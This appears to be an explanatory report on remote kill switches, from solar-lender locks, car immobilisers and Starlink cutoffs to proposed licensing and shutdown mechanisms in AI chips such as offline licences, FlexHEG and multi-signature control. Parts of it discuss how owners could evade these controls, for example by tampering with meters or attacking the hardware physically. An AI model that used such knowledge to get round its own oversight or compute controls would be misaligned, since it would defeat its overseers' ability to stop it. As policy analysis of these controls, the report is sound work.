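When someone else holds the switch, the user depends on that holder to keep accurate records, guard the password and correct mistakes quickly. The results have varied widely. In Uganda, a lender that could lock borrowers' solar power systems got many more of its loans repaid, and the loans helped families keep children in school. In Texas, police accused a man laid off by a car dealership of using a former colleague's password to disable more than 100 customers' cars. In Myanmar, SpaceX cut off satellite internet to fight online fraud, which also affected civilians who relied on it during a war.

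### A lender's lock in Uganda

The best evidence on lenders' locks comes from *Digital Collateral* (Gertler, Green and Wolfram, 2021), which reports a randomised trial run with Fenix International, then the largest seller of home solar systems in Uganda. Fenix's most popular system produced 10 watts, enough to run LED lamps and a radio and charge phones. Customers paid in small instalments, and if they missed one, the battery stopped supplying electricity until they paid again. Once a customer had paid off the system, Fenix could use the same lock as security for a new loan.

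In the trial, Fenix offered loans of 300,000 Ugandan shillings (about $81) just before school fees were due. Borrowers paid a deposit of 50,000 shillings and then owed 100 daily payments of 3,000. For the first few months, borrowers who missed a day's payment went a day without power but were not charged extra. The researchers randomly assigned about 3,300 interested customers to a control group or one of three groups that received different offers. People in the "surprise" group accepted a loan with a lock and then learned that there would be no lock.

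| Group | Terms when accepting | Actual terms | Took the loan | Principal repaid by day 150 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secured | Lock | Lock | 44% | 70% |
| Surprise | Lock | No lock | 46% | about 61% |
| Unsecured | No lock | No lock | 51% | 57% |

A lock can improve repayment by deterring people who expect to struggle, or by giving those who do borrow a reason to pay. Comparing the surprise group with the other two separates these effects. The surprise and secured groups had agreed to the same terms, so the 9-point gap between them comes from how borrowers behaved. The gap of about 4 points between the surprise and unsecured groups comes from who chose to borrow. Behaviour therefore accounts for about two-thirds of the improvement, although the estimate for who borrows is too imprecise to rule out no effect. Fenix sent everyone the same payment reminders, so the lock must have done more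 than remind people to pay.

After 200 days, 66% of secured borrowers had repaid in full, compared with 47% of unsecured borrowers. The working paper estimates that this 19-point fall in default raised the lender's annual return by 38 percentage points, while the journal version (Gertler, Green and Wolfram, 2024) puts the increase at 49 points. The secured loans in the trial still lost 3.7% a month. Fenix had relaxed its usual standards to get enough borrowers for the experiment. Its earlier loans, to customers with better records, had earned 5.1% a month. The lock made lending less risky, but Fenix still had to choose its borrowers carefully.

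A bank can sell a car it repossesses, but Fenix got nothing of value from a locked battery. Its lock was useful only as a threat, and carrying out the threat was a pure loss. In Gertler and colleagues' model, a harsher lock can therefore leave people worse off overall, even if lenders need to use it less often. The loss in the trial was considerable, with the median secured household's system locked for 50 of the first 200 days. Some of those households probably chose to pay only on days when they wanted light.

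Borrowers also gained from the loans. Among households with three school-aged children, a loan offer raised school enrollment from 88% to 91%, and the researchers found no significant harm to household finances. The median borrower paid 92% annual interest, which is high but normal for small loans in Uganda.

This was close to the best case for a lock held by someone else. Borrowers had already lived with the lock while paying for the solar system, so they knew what they were agreeing to, and one small payment restored the power. Still, 16% of loans began under the wrong contract, mostly because of administrative errors, even though researchers were checking Fenix's work. Fenix corrected most of these mistakes quickly, but such an error could expose a household to a lock it had never accepted.

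### American cars that wouldn't start

Lenders in the United States have fitted starter-interrupt devices to more than two million cars, according to Gertler and colleagues. Buyers often accept one because they have little choice. ABA Journal's *Rogue Repo Man Allegedly Disabled 100 Cars Remotely in Hack Attack* describes, for example, an Austin dealership that sold cars to people who would not otherwise have qualified for credit, if they accepted a device under the dashboard that could sound the horn or disable the ignition.

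The deal resembles the one in Uganda, but locking a car does more damage than leaving a family without electric light, because a borrower who can't drive may lose the wages that would have paid the loan.

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which accused lenders of using these devices unfairly, also found that in ordinary repossessions some lenders took cars from people who had paid on time or received an extension. In some cases the company had left the account marked as delinquent, or its staff had been slow to cancel the repossession order, according to Auto Remarketing's *CFPB focuses latest supervisory highlights on repo and insurance issues*. The bureau pointed out that borrowers couldn't reasonably avoid the harm, because they had already done what they believed would prevent it. If a remote lock relies on the same records, the same errors will disable the wrong cars.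 Borrowers will also lose a chance to correct the error by showing a receipt, since nobody has to come to the house.

Some states require safeguards. California requires dealers who finance their own sales to tell the buyer about the device in writing and to give warnings before using it, including one at least 48 hours ahead. After the lock engages, the buyer must still be able to start the car in an emergency for at least 24 hours. These rules give an honest borrower time to dispute a mistake or get to a hospital, but they depend on the person triggering the lock working for the lender and following its procedures.

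That assumption failed in Austin in 2010. The dealership, Texas Auto Center, had closed an employee's account when it laid him off, but he allegedly got back in through another employee's. Schneier's *Disabling Cars by Remote Control* quotes a report that he first searched for particular customers, then found a list of all 1,100 people whose cars had the device and started working through it alphabetically.

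More than 100 drivers found their cars disabled or their horns blaring. Police said some had to call tow trucks and some missed work without pay (Carlton, 2010, *Texan accused of disabling 100 cars over Internet*). *Ex-worker blamed for car immobilisation hack* (The Register, 2010) reports that the dealership first blamed a system failure, and that the trouble stopped only when it reset its passwords. Police charged a former worker with a felony, but the arrest came weeks later, too late to help the stranded drivers.

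Someone disabled customers' cars in alphabetical order, whether or not the drivers had kept up with their payments. One password gave access to every car, and apparently nothing in the system stopped the user. A daily limit or a requirement for a second person's approval would have limited the damage without much inconveniencing a dealership, which rarely needs to disable many cars at once. Such safeguards become more necessary as one switch controls more devices.

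### Stolen harvesters from Melitopol

A remote lock has also frustrated an occupying army. In spring 2022, Russian troops in the Ukrainian city of Melitopol took 27 farm machines worth nearly $5 million from Agrotek, a John Deere dealer, according to CNN's *Russians plunder US$5M farm vehicles from Ukraine*. They moved some of the machines more than 700 miles to Chechnya, where they found that they couldn't turn on the harvesters.

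CNN relied on an unnamed contact in Melitopol for this account. But the Swedish company Väderstad, which made some of the stolen equipment, also said that the machines had been remotely locked, according to DW's *How farm vehicles stolen by Russia were remotely disabled* (2022). Who locked them is less clear. Farm Equipment, a trade magazine, credits the dealership, while The Drive observed that the reports didn't identify anyone. How quickly the lock took effect is also unclear, because the troops spent several weeks removing the machines and may not have tried to start them until they reached Chechnya.

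The machines were still a dealer's stock, so the lock apparently harmed no one with a right to use them, but it didn't get them back either. CNN's contact said the thieves seemed to have found consultants in Russia who were trying to bypass the protection, and could sell the harvesters for parts even if that failed. A new harvester cost $300,000, so paying a specialist to unlock one could easily have been worthwhile. Unofficial software for John Deere machines was already circulating, and some American farmers used pirated Ukrainian versions to avoid the company's restrictions on repairs, according to DW.

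The news from Melitopol was not entirely welcome to those farmers. If someone can disable a machine in Chechnya, someone can presumably disable one in Kansas, and critics worry that a manufacturer could do so for any reason. The Melitopol case showed that the capability exists, but not that John Deere had ever used it against a paying customer.

### Trains that broke down after repairs

In Poland, the dispute is over locks that the trains' owners didn't know they had. In 2022, Lower Silesian Railways sent its Impuls trains for a major service. Newag, the manufacturer, bid for the work, but an independent workshop called SPS offered to do it for about $750,000 less. SPS took the first train apart and reassembled it according to the manual. The computer showed that everything was ready, but the train wouldn't move, and neither would the next one.

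SPS hired members of Dragon Sector, a group of Polish hackers, to find out why. BadCyber's *Dieselgate, but for trains* (2023) describes the locks they reported finding in the trains' software. Some engaged after a train had spent at least ten days at a competitor's workshop. Others engaged after a part was replaced, after a set distance or on a set date. The hackers eventually examined 29 trains from several operators and found undocumented features in 24.

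Newag denies installing such locks and called the allegations part of a negative campaign by its competitors, according to Railway Technology. The evidence against its denial is strong. Woźniak, a Polish writer on technology, reports that Poland's computer emergency response team judged the hackers' conclusions trustworthy. Another operator, Polregio, later reported that its Newag trains were failing to start in ways that matched the allegations, according to Gizmodo. It is also hard to think of an innocent reason for a train to need the coordinates of rival workshops. But the findings don't establish who ordered the locks.

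The dispute hurt passengers, who had no part in it. With its six longest trains out of service, the railway had to cut its timetable and crowd people into shorter trains. SPS faced penalties of more than $1,000 a day for each train stuck in its workshop. One date-based lock appears to have engaged a year late, when the train wasn't in for servicing, because its author had written the condition badly. A hidden lock can have bugs like any other software, and the people it affects won't know where to look for them.

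The hackers got a train started less than an hour before representatives arrived from Lower Silesian Railways, which was about to end SPS's contract. Their tool later got the other affected trains running. They also found a quick way to undo one of the locks from the driver's cab, but a software update removed that method after the media reported the first success. If BadCyber's account is right, somebody saw that the operators had found a way to undo the lock and took it away.

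Legal remedies took much longer. In December 2023, BadCyber found hardly any Polish institution that had done more than express interest. Krechetov and Savenkova, writing for the railway publisher ROLLINGSTOCK Agency, report that competition authorities and prosecutors did take up the case. But Newag sued SPS and the hackers for almost six million złoty (about €1.4 million), accusing them of defamation and of infringing its copyright by interfering with the trains' software. Woźniak's *Newag admits* reports that the company has since conceded that they did not modify the software.

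Someone who buys a car with a starter-interrupt device can at least read about it in the contract. The Polish railways' 20,000 pages of instructions didn't mention a lock, so the railways couldn't negotiate over it, test it or plan for it to fail. An undisclosed lock also damages trust in disclosed ones, because people will be less likely to believe a manufacturer that says "there is no kill switch."

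### Starlink in Myanmar

Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet service, is the clearest case of a company remotely disabling devices on a large scale. SpaceX can disable a single terminal by its identification number, according to an Ars Technica report quoted in Slashdot's *SpaceX Disables 2,500 Starlink Terminals Allegedly Used By Asian Scam Centers*. In Myanmar, the difficulty has been deciding which terminals to disable.

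Myanmar has been at war since a military coup in 2021. *In Myanmar, civilians bear consequences of Starlink cuts* (Freeman and Aung Naing Soe, 2026) reports that the army has fully or partly blocked the internet in an estimated 131 townships. Hospitals, schools, aid groups and resistance fighters there have few alternatives to Starlink. Criminal gangs also use it. They run large compounds near the Thai border where workers defraud people around the world, and they used Starlink more after Thailand cut their cross-border connections in February 2025.

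The Stimson Center's *Lifeline or Liability?* reports that by that month observers had already seen Starlink widely used in the compounds. An American senator wrote to SpaceX in July, and a congressional committee opened an investigation in October. On 21 October, SpaceX announced that it had disabled more than 2,500 terminals near suspected scam centres. The Sun (2025), a Malaysian newspaper, noted that the company didn't say when it had done so. SpaceX seems to have taken months to decide to turn off the terminals, although turning one off may take only seconds.

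This first cut was fairly precise because SpaceX picked terminals close to known compounds, but it reportedly missed some terminals at two of them. At least 30 other compounds were still active, and it was unclear whether they had lost their connections, according to the BBC's *SpaceX says it has cut Starlink services to Myanmar scam camps*. The following month, the US Justice Department obtained warrants to seize terminals and indicated that SpaceX should cut off the devices named.

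The company went much further in July 2026. On 2 July it began cutting off users and telling them by automated email, according to Burma News International's *Users Along Thailand-Myanmar Border Fear Isolation as SpaceX Restricts Starlink Internet Access*. Later that month, local service providers estimated that more than 20% of the active terminals in Myanmar had stopped working, according to DVB's *Starlink disruptions hit Myanmar amid crackdown on cyber scam hubs* (2026). American officials and Myanmar's military government had reportedly met in Tokyo in late June to discuss the scam centres. The timing suggests that the meeting influenced SpaceX, but doesn't prove it.

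Users told DVB that the cuts mainly hit terminals that had entered the country through northern Shan State, a suspected supply route for the gangs. If that was how SpaceX chose them, the method failed because smugglers sell to whoever pays, so a terminal's route into the country is weak evidence of who ended up with it. The cuts reached regions such as Magway and Sagaing that had nothing to do with the scam centres, according to Development Media Group, a news agency from western Myanmar.

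On 17 July, 255 civil society groups asked SpaceX to target only the gangs and leave everyone else's Starlink access in Myanmar intact, according to Burma News International's *255 CSOs Urge SpaceX to Spare Civilian Starlink Access in Myanmar*. Campaigners said nearly 800,000 students relied on Starlink to attend online schools run by the parallel civilian government, DVB reported.

A stricter rule followed on 17 August. A terminal would now work for only 30 days in a row outside the country where its owner had registered it. After that, the owner had to buy a more expensive plan, register the terminal locally or return it, according to Shan News' *Starlink Restrictions Threaten Humanitarian Operations in Myanmar’s Conflict Zones*. Many of the customers who most needed SpaceX's recovery route couldn't use it. Local registration was little use in Myanmar because Starlink has no licence to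 operate there, which is why people had registered in other countries. An official in Karenni State also said that civilians in conflict zones couldn't possibly pass Starlink's new identity checks.

The scammers had better alternatives than civilians did. By August, gangs south of the border town of Myawaddy had switched to fibre-optic cable, according to Burma News International's *Border Scam Centers Switch to Cable Internet as Starlink Signal Fails*. This is displacement again, but here the gangs moved to another service instead of another victim. A village under an army blackout can't order a fibre connection, so the cuts may well have hurt civilians for longer than they hurt the gangs.

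In wartime the consequences can be fatal. Freeman and Aung Naing Soe describe a resistance fighter in Sagaing who received an online message that a fighter jet had taken off and relayed it by walkie-talkie to loudspeakers in a nearby village, with only minutes to spare. In November 2026 the army bombed a place in the same region that had no internet and received no warning. Eleven people died, according to Radio Free Asia's *No internet, no advance warning* (2026). Nobody can know whether a warning would have saved them. DVB's *Satellite internet blackout in Rakhine State as 120 Starlink terminals go offline* (2026) reported that another 120 terminals went offline in Rakhine State later that month.

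### An approved list in Ukraine

In early 2026, Russian forces were using Starlink terminals inside Ukraine, including on attack drones. In February the Ukrainian government drew up a list of approved terminals, and SpaceX blocked the rest. Russian units began losing service within days.

The list was fail-closed, like most proposals for AI chips, so it also cut off Ukrainians who hadn't registered. But they could restore service by registering with their government, which ran the list and wanted them connected. In Myanmar, the government that controls licensing is the one that shut down the internet in resistance areas. The same technical control was therefore much easier on lawful users in Ukraine, mainly because they had an authority willing to vouch for them.

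Ukraine still depended on a private company's cooperation, because a government can control the list of approved users without controlling the switch. In 2022 SpaceX's chief executive, Elon Musk, had refused an emergency request to turn on Starlink coverage around Crimea for an attack on the Russian fleet.

### Foreign equipment and the fear of a hidden switch

Some kill switches worry people even though nobody has shown that the suspected holder has used them or, in some cases, that they exist. In 2025 Ruter, Oslo's public transport authority, tested an electric bus made by Yutong, a Chinese company. It found that Yutong could access the bus's battery and power controls over the mobile network for software updates and fault diagnosis. Ruter concluded that Yutong could in theory stop the bus, but did not accuse the company of having stopped one.

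Oslo was right to take seriously the capability its test demonstrated, but any maker that can remotely update a vehicle's essential software probably has a similar one. Tesla used remote updates to repair its flawed immobilisers. A city that blocks remote access must either give up quick repairs or inspect and install each update itself.

Solar inverters, which convert the current from solar panels into the form the grid uses, raise the same concern on a larger scale. Many are Chinese-made and connected to the internet, and turning off enough of them at once could destabilise a power grid. In May 2025, unnamed sources told journalists that American experts had found undocumented communication devices in some Chinese inverters. The sources didn't name the makers, and the devices could have an innocent purpose, so this is weak evidence of a planned attack.

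There is better evidence that inverter makers can lock out their customers. In November 2024, some American owners found that their inverters, made by the Chinese company Deye, had stopped working and displayed a message saying they weren't approved for use in the United States. Another company had the exclusive right to sell Deye's products there. This looks like a commercial dispute, like the one over the Polish trains, and it left ordinary owners without power from their panels. Lithuania had meanwhile passed a law to keep Chinese companies from remotely controlling its larger solar, wind and battery installations. Such a law makes sense even if the Chinese government has no hostile plans, because it also protects against disputes between companies. China has itself voiced suspicions about hidden controls in Nvidia's chips.

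The American dispute over a "kill switch" for drunk drivers involves a different kind of device. A 2021 law told the road-safety regulator to require new cars to have technology that detects an impaired driver and prevents or limits driving. Opponents in Congress, who fear government control of people's cars, tried to block funding for the rule in 2023, but the House of Representatives narrowly rejected the attempt. The regulator then missed its November 2024 deadline.

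The law describes a system that monitors the driver from inside the car, and it doesn't give the police or anyone else a remote command to stop the car. A false alarm is the more likely danger. If a system stopped a sober driver on one in every 10,000 trips, it would strand 100 people per million trips. Those people would need a quick way to get moving again, and so would a driver fleeing a fire or taking someone to hospital.

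In March 2025, after the United States suspended military aid and intelligence to Ukraine, some European politicians asked whether Washington could remotely disable the F-35 fighter jets it had sold to its allies. The Pentagon office that runs the programme said there was no kill switch, and no one has publicly produced evidence of one. But the jets need American software updates, spare parts and data about enemy defences. If the United States withheld these, the jets could still fly at first, but over the following months they would become harder to maintain and less useful in combat.

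## How would a shutdown control in an AI chip work?

An AI chip that needs regular licences would depend on whoever issues them, much as an ally's F-35s depend on American updates and parts. Researchers call this offline licensing because the chip can check a licence without an internet connection. Commercial chips already contain many of the components it requires.

### Digital signatures and one-time numbers

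A digital signature shows who approved a message and that nobody has altered it since. The authority creates two linked numbers called keys. It keeps one, the private key, secret and gives the other, the public key, to the chip maker, which puts it in every chip. To approve a message such as "chip 4071 may run for a week", the authority calculates a signature from the message and the private key. The chip uses the public key to check that the signature fits the message. Changing a single character of the message makes the check fail, and working out the private key from the public one would take today's computers impossibly long.

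The chip can therefore check that a licence is genuine without storing a secret. The immobilisers that researchers broke relied on a secret number, and anyone who learned it could imitate the key.

A signature doesn't stop an owner from reusing a genuine licence. One solution is a nonce, a random number that the chip generates and uses only once. The authority signs a licence for that nonce, and the chip rejects licences for any other. The embedded off-switch that Petrie proposed in 2025 uses 128-bit nonces. If a million chips each generated 20,000 nonces a day for five years, the chance that the next one matched any earlier one would be about one in ten trillion trillion.

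### One licence from start to finish

Suppose a data centre has just switched on an AI chip. The chip's allowance starts at zero, so it can't do any useful work yet. It generates a nonce, which the owner sends to the authority. The authority checks that the owner has approval to use the chip, then signs a licence containing the nonce and a permitted amount of work. When the owner loads the licence, the chip verifies the signature, checks the nonce and adds the permitted amount to its allowance.

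The chip then counts the allowance down as it works. If a new licence arrives before the count reaches zero, users notice nothing. Otherwise the chip stops, or slows to a fraction of its normal speed, until the owner loads another licence. The owner carries every message but gains nothing by tampering with them, because an altered licence fails the check and a lost one only stops the owner's chip.

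The chip needs a meter to count down. O'Gara and colleagues list several things it could measure, including running time, energy use, arithmetic operations and data moved to memory. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using a Firmware-Based Design* (Petrie, 2024) uses clock cycles, the regular ticks that pace a chip's work. Its example licence allows 10^15 cycles, which would last about a week on a chip running at 1.7 billion cycles per second. Cycles are easy to count, but the count is the same whether the chip is training a dangerous model or forecasting the weather. Petrie accepted this because he only wanted to turn whole chips on or off.

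A larger allowance means less paperwork for the owner but, like a longer licence, a slower shutdown.

### Adding the check to existing chips

Petrie's 2024 design would deliver the licence check as a firmware update and rely on three security features that many chips already have. Firmware verification, also called secure boot, prevents a chip from starting with firmware that its maker hasn't signed, so the owner can't load a modified version that lacks the check. Rollback protection blocks older signed firmware that predates the check. Secure memory keeps a record of used licences that survives a loss of power and that the owner can't easily rewrite. Nvidia's public description of its H100 chip implies that the chip has all three features, but doesn't show how much secure memory is free.

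Free memory matters because the main version of this design uses numbered licences instead of nonces. Each licence works on only one chip, and the chip accepts a licence only if its number is higher than the last one used. Recording the new number could permanently use up a bit of memory, and Petrie guessed that a chip might have only tens or hundreds of bits to spare. If a chip had 100 bits and used one per licence, each licence would have to last about 18 days to keep the chip running for five years. The chip would also need some bits in reserve, because switching it off forfeits the rest of the current licence. A chip without suitable memory could use nonces, but it would need fresh authorisation every time it started.

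Petrie estimated that a proof of concept would take three months and a more robust version six, and that the update could within a year reach chips already in use. He compared this to the limits on cryptocurrency mining that Nvidia introduced in 2021. Those limits were probably harder to build, because the chip had to detect a particular kind of work.

A year looks optimistic for chips already sold. Only the chip maker can sign the firmware, so the plan needs the maker's help, and owners then have to install the update. Hyundai and Kia owners had good reason to want their free anti-theft update, yet only about 40% of eligible cars had it after almost two years. Chip owners would have less reason to install an update that restricts their chips. Petrie suggests compelling owners by law if possible, or otherwise making the update a condition of the warranty or of easy approval for future purchases.

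The main weakness Petrie admits is physical attack, since the owner has the chip in hand. He expects such attacks to need expensive equipment and to be hard to repeat reliably on thousands of chips.

### Slowing the chip to 1%

Kulp and colleagues at RAND, an American research organisation, proposed offline licensing in January 2024, before Petrie worked out his firmware version. In their scheme, according to Ansari, a chip whose licence has expired falls to 1% of its computing performance. A leading developer's 100,000 chips would then do the work of 1,000. That would be too little for the largest training runs, but an owner who had merely missed a renewal might still be able to save work in progress.

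RAND's version could use meters that chips already have. The H100 counts arithmetic operations, memory accesses and data transfers to other chips, and tracks its power use. The chip maker would need to add logic that compares these counts with the limit in the licence. Ansari considers this the cheapest approach to metering but also the weakest against a determined adversary, because engineers designed the counters for finding faults and firmware can access them.

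The RAND team recognised that owners might tamper with the meters. Petrie reports that the team suggested having a chip take several different readings and check that they agree. An owner would then have to falsify all of them consistently, which is harder but still possible.

### Thousands of independent checks

The firmware design has a single licence check, so one successful attack on it unlocks the whole chip. Petrie's embedded off-switch would instead scatter thousands of small security blocks among the chip's ordinary circuits. Each block generates its own nonces, checks its own licences and tracks its own allowance. It also does a simple but essential job, such as adding numbers or directing data, and stops when its allowance runs out. To use the chip without a licence, an attacker would have to defeat most of the blocks without damaging the circuits around them.

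Each block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, the tiny switches that make up a chip, so ten thousand blocks would add at most 400 million. That is about 0.5% of the 80 billion in an H100. Petrie also recommends mixing several kinds of block, so that a flaw in one kind doesn't unlock the chip. Some would use different cryptography, and others would use none and check the licence against a long secret stored in the block.

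The blocks would take up little area, but fitting thousands of them around the chip's other circuits would complicate the engineers' work, and a fault in them could stop a lawful owner's chip. Each renewal also requires sending the nonces out of the data centre. Petrie puts them at about 10 kilobytes per renewal, but 10,000 nonces of 128 bits come to 160 kilobytes. Most data centres could easily send either amount, but the most secure ones are cut off from outside networks to prevent leaks, and their operators may object to exporting random-looking data that they can't interpret.

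| Design | Hardware needed | Cost | Time | Weak point its authors admit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Petrie's firmware version | Secure boot, rollback protection, secure memory | No total given; three to six months of development | Up to a year | Physical attacks |
| RAND's version | Existing meters plus logic to enforce the licence | No figure | 18 months to 4 years, then 4 more to spread (an estimate for such mechanisms in general) | Tampering with the meters |
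| Petrie's embedded off-switch | Thousands of security blocks in a new chip | About 0.5% of the chip's area | Years, with no exact figure | Long lead time; faults could block lawful use |

These designs could follow one another. Petrie meant the firmware version to come first, so that regulators could set up the licensing process while engineers built more secure hardware.

### FlexHEG: a supervisor beside the chip

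All three designs check only whether a chip has permission to run. Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or FlexHEG, would also let the authority set rules about what the chip computes. Petrie and colleagues propose sealing a security processor, which they call a "guarantee processor", in with the AI chip. It would sit between the chip and the outside world and could inspect the data and instructions going in and out. For example, it could allow ordinary work but require a licence for any training run above a certain size. A firmware update could change the rules without new hardware.

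If someone tried to open the sealed enclosure, the device would erase its secret keys, and it could also blow microscopic fuses to permanently disable the AI chip. An early outline, *flex HEGs memo* (2024), required that no technically viable method could bypass the check without destroying the chip. The 2025 reports keep that goal but say early versions may have to compromise on security.

The compromise seems unavoidable. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) found only four devices on sale with the top rating under FIPS 140, an American security standard for cryptographic hardware. Those devices are small security processors. An enclosure for an AI chip would have to be as hard to open as theirs while letting out far more heat.

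Petrie and Aarne compare several ways to add a guarantee processor. Building it into the AI chip would be the most secure option but would take the longest. Another company could make it as a separate part, such as a replacement for the card that connects the chip to the network, and this part might fit existing machines. A firmware version would be quicker still but would inherit the weaknesses of the hardware it ran on. Software alone could produce trustworthy records of what a chip had done but couldn't stop the owner from running something else.

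They suggest keeping the added cost to 1% or 2% in normal use, 5% if regulations require the device, or 20% if leaders strongly support it. These limits are rough guesses at what buyers would tolerate, and nobody has shown that a finished device would stay within them. Ansari says no published study has measured how much the AI chip would slow down if all its data had to pass through the guarantee processor.

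Another limit of FlexHEG, which better engineering can't remove, is that a guarantee processor can monitor a computation but not what people do with the result. Petrie and colleagues give the example of a model searching software for security flaws, where the computation may look the same whether the user wants to repair the flaws or exploit them.

### Who signs the licences?

*Resourced Authority* (2026) argues that whoever holds the key that signs licences is in practice the governing authority. Designers would split that power among several signatories so that no one body controls the switch alone. Petrie's firmware paper suggests requiring signatures from, for example, two-thirds of an approved group of regulators. Petrie and colleagues consider licences that need approval from any one of a set of governments, a majority, or all of them.

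These rules have very different effects, because an authority stops a chip by refusing to sign. Requiring more signatures makes it harder to run a chip without broad approval, but easier to shut one down. With three signatories, the choices are:

| Signatures needed to keep a chip running | Refusals needed to stop it |
|---|---|
| 1 of 3 | 3 |
| 2 of 3 | 2 |
| 3 of 3 | 1 |

If every regulator must sign for a chip to keep running, any one of them can shut it down by refusing, which leaves room for abuse. Under a two-thirds rule with nine regulators, a chip needs six signatures, so any four regulators can stop it. If one signature is enough, no government can shut down a chip alone, but any government can keep its own developers running. Rivals who want to restrain each other would prefer unanimity, while an importing country that fears being cut off would prefer a single-signature rule. A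 majority rule is probably the best compromise, although it doesn't protect a country whose rivals form a majority.

Ansari classes the idea of requiring several parties to approve a training run as speculative and reports that no prototype exists. The unsolved problems he lists include choosing the signatories, managing their keys, and dealing with a signatory that doesn't respond, which has the same effect as one that refuses.

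Splitting the licence key also doesn't stop the chip maker from bypassing the regulator. In Petrie's firmware design, the maker signs the firmware that contains the regulator's public key, so it could release a version with a different public key or no licence check. The embedded off-switch avoids this by building the public key into the circuit. But nobody could then replace the key on existing chips if a thief stole the matching private key, so Petrie suggests using different keys for different batches.

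FlexHEG offers other ways to limit a switch holder. One is to build a rule into every device, which generally applies it to everyone, whereas a government that controls individual licences can single out one company. Owners could also bind their own chips to a set of rules for a fixed period, provided their rivals did the same. The "bill of rights" for unlicensed chips would help too, though Petrie and colleagues warn that designers couldn't reliably fix mistakes in it later, because owners who benefited from a loophole would avoid the update.

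*Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024), a working paper from the Center for a New American Security, supports offline licensing but says that this doesn't imply an ability to shut chips down remotely at will, which it doesn't advocate. The paper is right that a licence already issued stays valid until the chip uses it up, which gives the owner some warning. But if the issuer may refuse renewal for any reason, it can still shut the chip down at will, just not immediately. Limiting that power would require rules about when the issuer may refuse.

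### What already exists

Much of the technology is already in everyday use. According to the CNAS paper, iPhones use built-in hardware to block unauthorised software, and Google remotely checks that the chips in its data centres have not been compromised. Such checks often use attestation, in which a chip signs a report about its own state, such as which firmware it is running. A licensing authority could use attestation to confirm that a chip had the licence check installed. To prevent stockpiling, it could also require proof that an owner had used earlier licences before it issued more.

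The H100 has attestation as well as secure boot, but Nvidia built them to protect customers' data and software. According to Petrie and Aarne, the related system for protecting data during processing worked within one server in early 2025, but not yet across many. Large training runs use thousands of servers, so checking a whole run would need more than the H100 offered at the time.

Intel On Demand was the closest commercial precedent for paid permission to use a chip. Intel sold server processors with some specialised circuits switched off, and customers could pay to activate them (Tom's Hardware, *Intel quietly kills controversial 'pay as you go' chip licensing initiative*). The company archived the project's public code in November 2025. HotHardware's *Intel Appears To Kill Pay-To-Unlock CPU Feature Model* reports that the scheme was unpopular and that Intel's newer Xeon 6 processors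 don't include it.

Intel On Demand showed that a company can sell chips whose functions depend on a digital licence. But it controlled only optional features, so a customer without a licence still had a working processor and little reason to try to bypass the licence check. RAND cited it as commercially viable, but its viability now looks doubtful.

In *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance*, published in July 2026, Princeton researchers Ma and Forzani describe circuits for the last step, slowing the chip. The circuits restrict the chip's access to its own fast memory. In a simulation of Nvidia's A100, cutting one memory resource to an eighth of normal reduced performance by as much as 80%. Shrinking one part of the memory made the model much slower at reading a prompt but hardly affected how fast it wrote the answer. Adding a delay to the same memory greatly slowed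 writing but hardly affected reading, so a reliable throttle would need to combine several restrictions.

The circuits would add fewer than about 10,000 one-bit storage elements to the chip. Performance settled at its new level within 80,000 clock cycles, or less than a tenth of a millisecond on a chip running at a billion cycles per second. But an 80% cut is much milder than RAND's 99%. An owner with 100,000 throttled chips would still have the equivalent of 20,000. Ma and Forzani also assume that nobody can alter the chip's hardware, and they leave the signal that triggers the throttle to others. Their work is good evidence that a chip maker could build the slowing mechanism with little extra circuitry, but they didn't test a licensing system or its resistance to attack.

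FlexHEG has a prototype too, which measures an AI chip's power use in detail from outside the chip. The readings could help check an owner's account of what the chip has been doing, but they can't stop it.

Nvidia's Sentry, which the press described in September 2026 as a hardware "kill switch", can quarantine AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, within milliseconds of their crossing a security boundary (Lacsina, *Nvidia builds hardware ‘kill switch’ to stop AI agents that go rogue*). It does not disable the chip. Nvidia has moved further on location verification, and by December 2026 it was requiring cloud companies outside the United States to run its verification tool (Udinmwen, 2026, *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*).

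### How long would it take?

Ansari's April 2026 survey sorts mechanisms into four levels of readiness. Physical inspection of data centres is deployable now. Remote attestation that builds on existing commercial security is "near-term", meaning it needs engineering but no fundamental research. Off-switches, FlexHEG, and licensing strong enough to resist a hostile state are in the third level, "requires R&D". Multi-party approval is in the last, speculative level.

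Ansari cites an estimate by Aarne and colleagues that leading chip firms would need 18 months to 4 years to develop mechanisms of this kind and another 4 years to spread them widely enough, for a total of 5.5 to 8 years. Petrie and Aarne reach a similar total of 3.7 to 7.9 years for FlexHEG hardware built into AI chips. That includes one to four years to add it to all the leading designs, then 2.7 to 3.9 years for the previous generation of chips to stop being useful for the most advanced AI. Aarne worked on both estimates, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent estimates would be.

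If chip makers began serious work at the start of 2027, the process would finish between late 2030 and the start of 2035, according to these estimates. Better AI tools might shorten the design stage, but factories would still have to make the new chips and owners would have to replace the old ones. The replacement estimate assumes the world's stock of AI chips keeps growing very quickly. If growth slows, older chips will stay important for longer.

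Those older chips will keep working after new ones arrive. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) points out that a significant share of the world's computing power would remain outside any hardware scheme during the transition. Petrie's firmware update could bring in some of the older chips, but only those that have the right security features and whose owners install the update.

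## Could buyers and smugglers get around it?

A well-funded buyer could probably get around a shutdown control eventually, but might not need to. Tens of millions of chips without the control would still be running, and a Chinese company that couldn't get the newest chips could use Chinese-made ones or rent computing power abroad. The control could still make smuggling slower and more expensive, though how much that helps depends on the purpose.

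### Thieves and diverting buyers

A phone thief in London sells a single device for £300 to £400 and wants to get rid of it quickly. Diverted AI chips are sold in much larger deals. CNAS's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025) describes a smuggler who reportedly handled a $120 million order for servers containing 2,400 Nvidia H100s, or $50,000 per chip. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes shipments ranging from a handful of chips to 10,000 that go straight into a data centre. Buyers of the largest shipments have thousands of identical chips in a private building and can study them for years.

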